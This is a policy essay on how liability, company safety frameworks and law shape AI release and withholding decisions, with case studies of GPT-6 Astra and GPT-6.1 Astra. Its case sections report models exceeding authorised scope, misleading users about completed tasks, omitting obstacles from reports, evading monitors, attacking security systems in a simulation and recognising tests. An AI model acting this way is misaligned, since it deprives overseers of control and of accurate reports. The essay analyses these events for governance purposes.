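Companies can also be sued for slowing development together. In September, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow development after Amodei called for it. The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down on its own for safety (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Amodei had foreseen the problem and suggested that the government permit certain safety discussions between competitors. A judge has refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't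 Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*), but that ruling doesn't establish that any agreement existed. For now, a developer takes less legal risk by deciding on its own to withhold a model than by agreeing with rivals to do so.

### Whether liability rewards withholding

Liability rewards careful release when developers who take reasonable care don't have to pay, and rewards withholding when developers have to pay for all harm regardless of care. Suppose, with invented figures, that a release would earn the developer $20 million, give other people benefits worth $60 million beyond what they pay, and cause $30 million of harm. Safeguards would cost $5 million and reduce the harm to $18 million. The developer's own result, in millions of dollars, depends on the rule:

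| Rule | Release without safeguards | Release with safeguards | Withhold | Developer's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 20 | 15 | 0 | Release without safeguards |
| Liability for lack of care | −10 | 15 | 0 | Release with safeguards |
| Liability for all harm | −10 | −3 | 0 | Withhold |

Counting everyone's gains and losses, release with safeguards is worth $57 million, release without them $50 million, and withholding nothing. Liability for all harm therefore leads the developer to withhold, the worst choice in this example, because it pays for the harm but can't collect the $60 million of benefits that go to others. If those benefits were zero, even a careful release would lose $3 million overall, and liability for all harm would rightly lead the developer to withhold. Liability only for lack of care would then lead to a release that does more harm than good, unless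 courts treated the release itself as careless.

Liability for lack of care also works better than liability for all harm when much of the harm goes untraced. If victims could prove only 36% of the harm, a developer liable for all of it would earn about 9.2 without safeguards and 8.5 with them, so it would release without them. A developer liable only for lack of care would still earn 15 by being careful.

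Actual law is less severe than the table's last row, because even strict product liability requires a defect. It still pushes a developer towards withholding if the developer is rich, its model is easy to identify and the benefits go mostly to strangers, because Anna may have a claim and Ben almost never does. That pressure is much weaker for a company that has few assets, or whose victims can't tell which model hurt them because its weights are open. Withholding a model doesn't protect the developer from claims over internal use.

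The law can also discourage developers from keeping the control that makes a release safer. A developer that hosts its model keeps records that victims can use against it, and in Europe it stays liable for failing to provide updates. A developer that publishes weights may escape later claims because it no longer controls the model. Courts could correct this by applying the developer's duty of care to the decision to give up control. A company would then have to justify publishing weights if hosting the model would have served the same users more safely.

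## Meeting the rules and recording the reasons

A developer can use liability law to estimate what a mistake might cost, but only a court can decide afterwards whether the developer made one. Governments and developers also write rules that set conditions in advance. Most of these rules apply when a company wants to release a model or when a model crosses a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that requires extra safeguards. Almost none apply when a company withholds a useful model from people who need it.

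### What the companies require of themselves

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. It covers only severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, and the Critical threshold if it creates a meaningful danger of a new kind. Before releasing a High model, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model also needs such safeguards during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified them.

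A committee of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the tests and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and can do so without the group's participation, so the group cannot block a decision by delaying. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Everyone with a formal say in the decision is therefore part of the company that would profit from the release.

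The group considers how capable the model is, what harm it could do, how well the safeguards work, and how much risk other companies' models already create. The listed factors don't include the benefits of release or the harm from delay. The instruction that comes closest to addressing harm from delay is to recommend measures that disrupt the company's work as little as possible.

The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the framework's attention to misaligned models in internal use, but objects that it doesn't specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. Without that, the commentary argues, the framework isn't much of a commitment. The objection is fair, because two honest committees could interpret the framework's word "sufficiently" differently and both claim to have followed the rule.

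Anthropic once committed to pausing training if a model's abilities outran its safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, replaced that commitment with regular public risk reports and a roadmap of planned safety work. Anthropic would now delay a dangerous model only while it believed it had a significant lead. It reasoned that the world could become less safe if careful developers paused while careless ones carried on.

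The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, sets Critical Capability Levels for dangers such as cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. When a model reaches one of these levels, the company prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must approve the safety case before a public launch.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
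|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a requirement? | A High or Critical level of ability | Dangerous abilities, and a schedule of risk reports | A Critical Capability Level |
| Who decides? | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | A corporate governance body |
| Do benefits or delay count? | Not among the listed grounds | Yes, as the danger of leaving the lead to careless rivals | Yes, as a general aim of preserving access and innovation |
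| Do the rules cover internal use? | Yes, with the strictest rules for Critical models | Yes, through the risk reports | Yes, for large-scale use of models that could greatly speed up AI research |
| What if a rival goes ahead? | OpenAI may relax its safeguards on three conditions | Anthropic may stop delaying if it has no significant lead | DeepMind may adopt some measures only if others do |

OpenAI's conditions allow it to relax its safeguards only after it rigorously confirms that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must also publicly admit that it is relaxing them, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are stricter than the usual excuse that somebody else will release the model. But if every developer only had to be slightly more careful than the least careful one, the least careful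 developer would in effect set the standard for all of them. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but it works only if OpenAI compares its model with more than the latest rival's.

### GPT-6 Astra: released with restrictions

OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical cyber threshold. It paused the internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet new security requirements and let the rest continue. Axios suggested this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk.

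*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said on 18 August it was rewriting the framework, and that its new monitoring needs about 20% more computing. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and declared its safeguards good enough for release. The release began two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

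The evidence for the classification was strong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which the company's experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. In 29 hours, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack for a version that lacked some protections. Adapting the attack to the official version took another 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 realistic challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. These results therefore support a large increase in ability but do not fully confirm the most alarming finding, and OpenAI chose the more cautious classification.

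It released the model with its strongest functions restricted. A small group of testers would get the advanced cyber functions first, followed by vetted defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI measured how much of each kind of work the model completed:

| Task | Ordinary access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Prove that a flaw can be exploited | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulate an attack to test defences | 7.4% | 76.9% |

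With Daybreak Blue, Astra also completed every test of finding, analysing and patching flaws. But it fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a separate evaluation of advanced cyber work, so even approved defenders didn't get the unrestricted model. A clinic's technician without approval would struggle to prove that a suspected flaw was real, and defenders often use such proof to persuade a supplier to fix a flaw.

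OpenAI followed the steps in its procedure. The company wrote a report on the safeguards, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the leadership found the safeguards sufficient. It is harder to check whether they were sufficient. In the 2025 version of the framework, OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached Critical, and the examples of safeguards are for High models. *Path to Astra* names two dangers that the safeguards had to address, malicious users and a model acting without permission, but doesn't say what would count as enough protection against either. OpenAI appears to have worked out what Critical safeguards required in the same weeks that it judged whether Astra had them.

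OpenAI also restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. It says the new security requirements were in place by then. Whether the restart satisfied the rule to halt development depends on when OpenAI specified the Critical safeguards, and *Path to Astra* doesn't give that date.

The tests of the safeguards were encouraging but incomplete. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into cyber misuse, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and had other filters as backup. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The company also found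 that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when told to, which weakens one of the protections the release relied on.

A framework also depends on the people who apply it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: held back

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, as soon as October. TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model went beyond users' requests, sometimes without permission, and misled them about which tasks it had completed.

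Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between a lazy model that stops at every obstacle and one that never stops and may do things nobody authorised. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The persistence that would have made it more useful may therefore have contributed to the safety concerns.

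The Preparedness Framework didn't clearly require OpenAI to hold the model back. Staying within authorised scope isn't one of the three abilities it tracks. The framework lists it, without a score, as one of several arguments that a company could use to show that a model is safe. The framework also commits OpenAI to publishing its reasoning for major deployments, but largely doesn't cover decisions not to deploy. OpenAI therefore applied a standard that outsiders couldn't see, and its own rules didn't require it to show them the test results.

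Independent researchers mostly approved. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected their responses:

- Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it great news but wanted independent oversight, and noted that OpenAI hadn't publicly defined what it meant by scope and authorisation. He warned that training a model to do better on the tests it had failed might not cure the underlying fault.
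- Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield considered it a small step and wanted governments to set enforceable limits.
- Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone would debate the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

The comparison with brakes is partly right, because failing to stop when told is a basic fault in an agent with access to files and accounts. But carmakers have to meet public braking standards, and no such standard exists for AI agents. Baronchelli accepted that the published information doesn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. The better argument for holding the model back is that customers still had GPT-6 Astra. They only went without the improvement for a few weeks, so OpenAI didn't need overwhelming evidence of danger to justify the delay.

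OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The next day, it described new procedures in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches customers. OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access.

The new model doesn't clearly settle the earlier concern. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That resembles the second fault for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1. The new version may still have improved greatly on GPT-6.1. Unless OpenAI publishes both models' results on the same tests, outsiders can't tell whether the model improved enough to meet OpenAI's standard or OpenAI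 lowered the standard. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, which makes good results less reassuring.

### What the law requires

Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer places a model on the market when it first makes the model available there in the course of business, even free of charge. Hosted access and downloads both count. Purely internal use generally doesn't, unless it is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. The Act mostly doesn't cover research and testing done before a model is placed on the market.

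The EU AI Act applies to some unreleased models. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the computing threshold for systemic risk, which can happen before training ends. Once the model is on the market, the developer must test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, and the Commission can require the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

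California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. SB 53 does not give the state power to veto a launch.

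New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed that ban and brought the law closer to California's, so it now relies mainly on published frameworks and prompt incident reports.

Legal duties can lead a company to consider more risks. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026). It includes harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had removed from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier. But legal duties can also make a company's promises vaguer. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, so a company's lawyers will prefer "sufficiently minimize" to a percentage that the company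 might miss.

The federal government has acted mostly without a statute written for AI. In June 2026 it used export controls to stop access to Fable 5, and that month it also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. A request is quicker than a law, but it has no published test and no appeal, so other developers can't use it to tell what the government would accept. When OpenAI delayed Astra in August, a White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily.

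CBS News reported on 28 September that President Trump would meet leading AI companies the next day. At the meeting, he and six technology companies signed a White House accord that promises internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor could still expose a company that ignored its own framework, as long as the company doesn't choose the auditor's questions.

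### Who should have to justify the choice

Critics sometimes say these rules require developers to justify releasing a model but treat withholding it as the safe default. They are right that the rules don't require a justification for withholding. A developer could withhold a model that would protect thousands of clinics without breaking any of the rules described here. The rules don't require a committee to estimate what Ben loses or anyone to sign a report explaining why he should wait.

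The claim is less accurate about what the rules include. Developers can release a model below the thresholds with little or no justification, and even above them the American state laws require disclosure rather than permission. OpenAI's rule for Critical models, its new reviews and California's reports on internal use are also moving the burden from releasing models to building and running them. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called for a limit on the most powerful systems until there are reliable ways to control them. Under such a limit, a developer would have to justify making the model at all.

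How heavy the burden should be depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose a beneficial release would do good worth G and a harmful one would do damage of L. If p is the chance that the release is beneficial, release has the better expected result when:

p > L / (L + G)

With a gain of 10 and a loss of 15, as in the earlier two-period example, p must exceed 60%. Someone who counts harm twice as heavily as missed benefits would use a loss of 30 and require p to exceed 75%. A board that requires 95% certainty treats a harmful release as 19 times as bad as a missed beneficial one. That may be reasonable for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, but it probably isn't for one that drafts emails.

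There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the developer that wants to release a dangerous model. It knows more about the model than anyone else and expects to profit, while people like Anna bear risks they never accepted. Publishing the weights also removes everyone's chance to correct a mistake. When the evidence is evenly balanced, the developer is therefore the fairest party to ask for more proof.

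The main argument against the burden is that it obscures the harm people suffer from a delay. That harm is already hard to trace, as it is with drug approval, and a rule that counts only the harm from release makes it even easier to overlook. The burden can also favour rich companies, which can afford long safety cases, and it may encourage a developer to keep using a model internally while everyone else waits. It also does little good if the same company writes the standard and decides whether it has met it.

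Toh and Jain compare three possible judges. Developers can decide quickly, but nobody verifies their findings. Regulators have authority but tend to be slow and use crude thresholds. Toh and Jain prefer an independent body that would check the evidence and set the conditions of access. They would give a model the narrowest access in its tier until its developer shows that its safeguards work. They also warn against locking down systems that pose little risk.

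An independent judge would remove the conflict of interest but would not account for the missing victims unless its instructions required it to consider them. The fairest arrangement is to require a justification for release once a model crosses a threshold, and for withholding if the developer has good evidence that the model would prevent serious harm. The justification for withholding could be short, consisting mostly of the test the developer is waiting for and the defenders it is helping in the meantime. Developers shouldn't have to publish reasons for shelving every unfinished product.

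### A one-page decision record

A board can meet both demands by completing a single page before it votes. The invented example below concerns a hosted model that finds software flaws. The figures cover the next six months.

| Entry | What the board writes |
|---|---|
| Options considered | A: public hosted access with safeguards now. B: selected defenders for 90 days, then the public. C: internal use only. |
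| Baseline | Without a release, we expect 600 serious break-ins. A rival will probably offer a similar model in about five months. |
| Who gains and loses | A enables 40 break-ins and prevents 60. Well-staffed hospitals gain and clinics without a technician lose. B enables 10 and prevents 50. Customers of our partners gain and other defenders wait. C enables and prevents none. We gain a research lead and the clinics gain nothing. |
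| Evidence | Outside testers bypassed the safeguards twice in 500 hours. The figure for prevented break-ins rests on partners' promises to patch and is weak. |
| Decision and forecast | B. We see a 70% chance that partners patch most serious flaws within 90 days and a 5% chance that an intruder gets in through a partner. |
| Conditions for reversal | Open access sooner if a rival releases an equivalent. Suspend a partner whose account an intruder uses. |
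| Date of review | Day 60, with the results published by day 90. |
| Dissent | Two of nine members prefer A. They expect public access to prevent 90 break-ins rather than 60. |

The majority estimates that A would leave 580 break-ins, B 560 and C 600. The dissenters estimate 550 for A. They therefore disagree about only one number, which the board can investigate. If the record contained only the vote, a later reader might think the two dissenters cared less about safety.

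The record also helps reviewers resist outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the people making it could have known. In a 1988 study, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave people descriptions of medical decisions, including the odds of success, and varied only whether the patient recovered or died. People rated the same decision as worse when the patient died, although many agreed the result shouldn't matter.

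Suppose an intruder steals a partner's account during the 90 days and attacks the clinic where Anna is a patient. Reviewers without a record will tend to find the danger obvious and the board reckless. A record lets them see that the board gave this a 5% chance and judge whether that was reasonable on the evidence. If a tester had already reported that the partner's passwords were weak and the board ignored the report, it decided badly. Ignoring the report would have been a bad decision even if no attack had followed. If nobody could have known about the weakness, the decision may have been sound.

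Reviewers need many cases to tell whether forecasts of 5% were right. A developer that gives each of twenty independent release decisions a 5% chance of serious misuse should expect about one case of it, and has a 64% chance of at least one. If the forecasts were accurate, the chance of five or more cases would be about 1 in 400. Reviewers who found five could therefore conclude that the board habitually underestimates the danger, even if it had an explanation for each case. They can check decisions to withhold in the same way, by comparing the number of break-ins the board expected a delay to allow with the best later estimate.

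The safest way to review a decision is to give the record first to reviewers who don't know how it turned out. This is impossible after a famous attack but feasible for most decisions. Someone outside the team should keep a dated, unalterable copy of the record so that nobody can revise the forecasts after the result is known.

Even with a written record, a board can choose figures to suit a decision it has already made, and members may leave out their real doubts because a court might read them. Both are harder to do if dissenters write their own entry and an outside reviewer reads it unedited. The most dangerous technical details can go in a sealed appendix, but the options considered, the forecasts and the review date rarely need to be secret.
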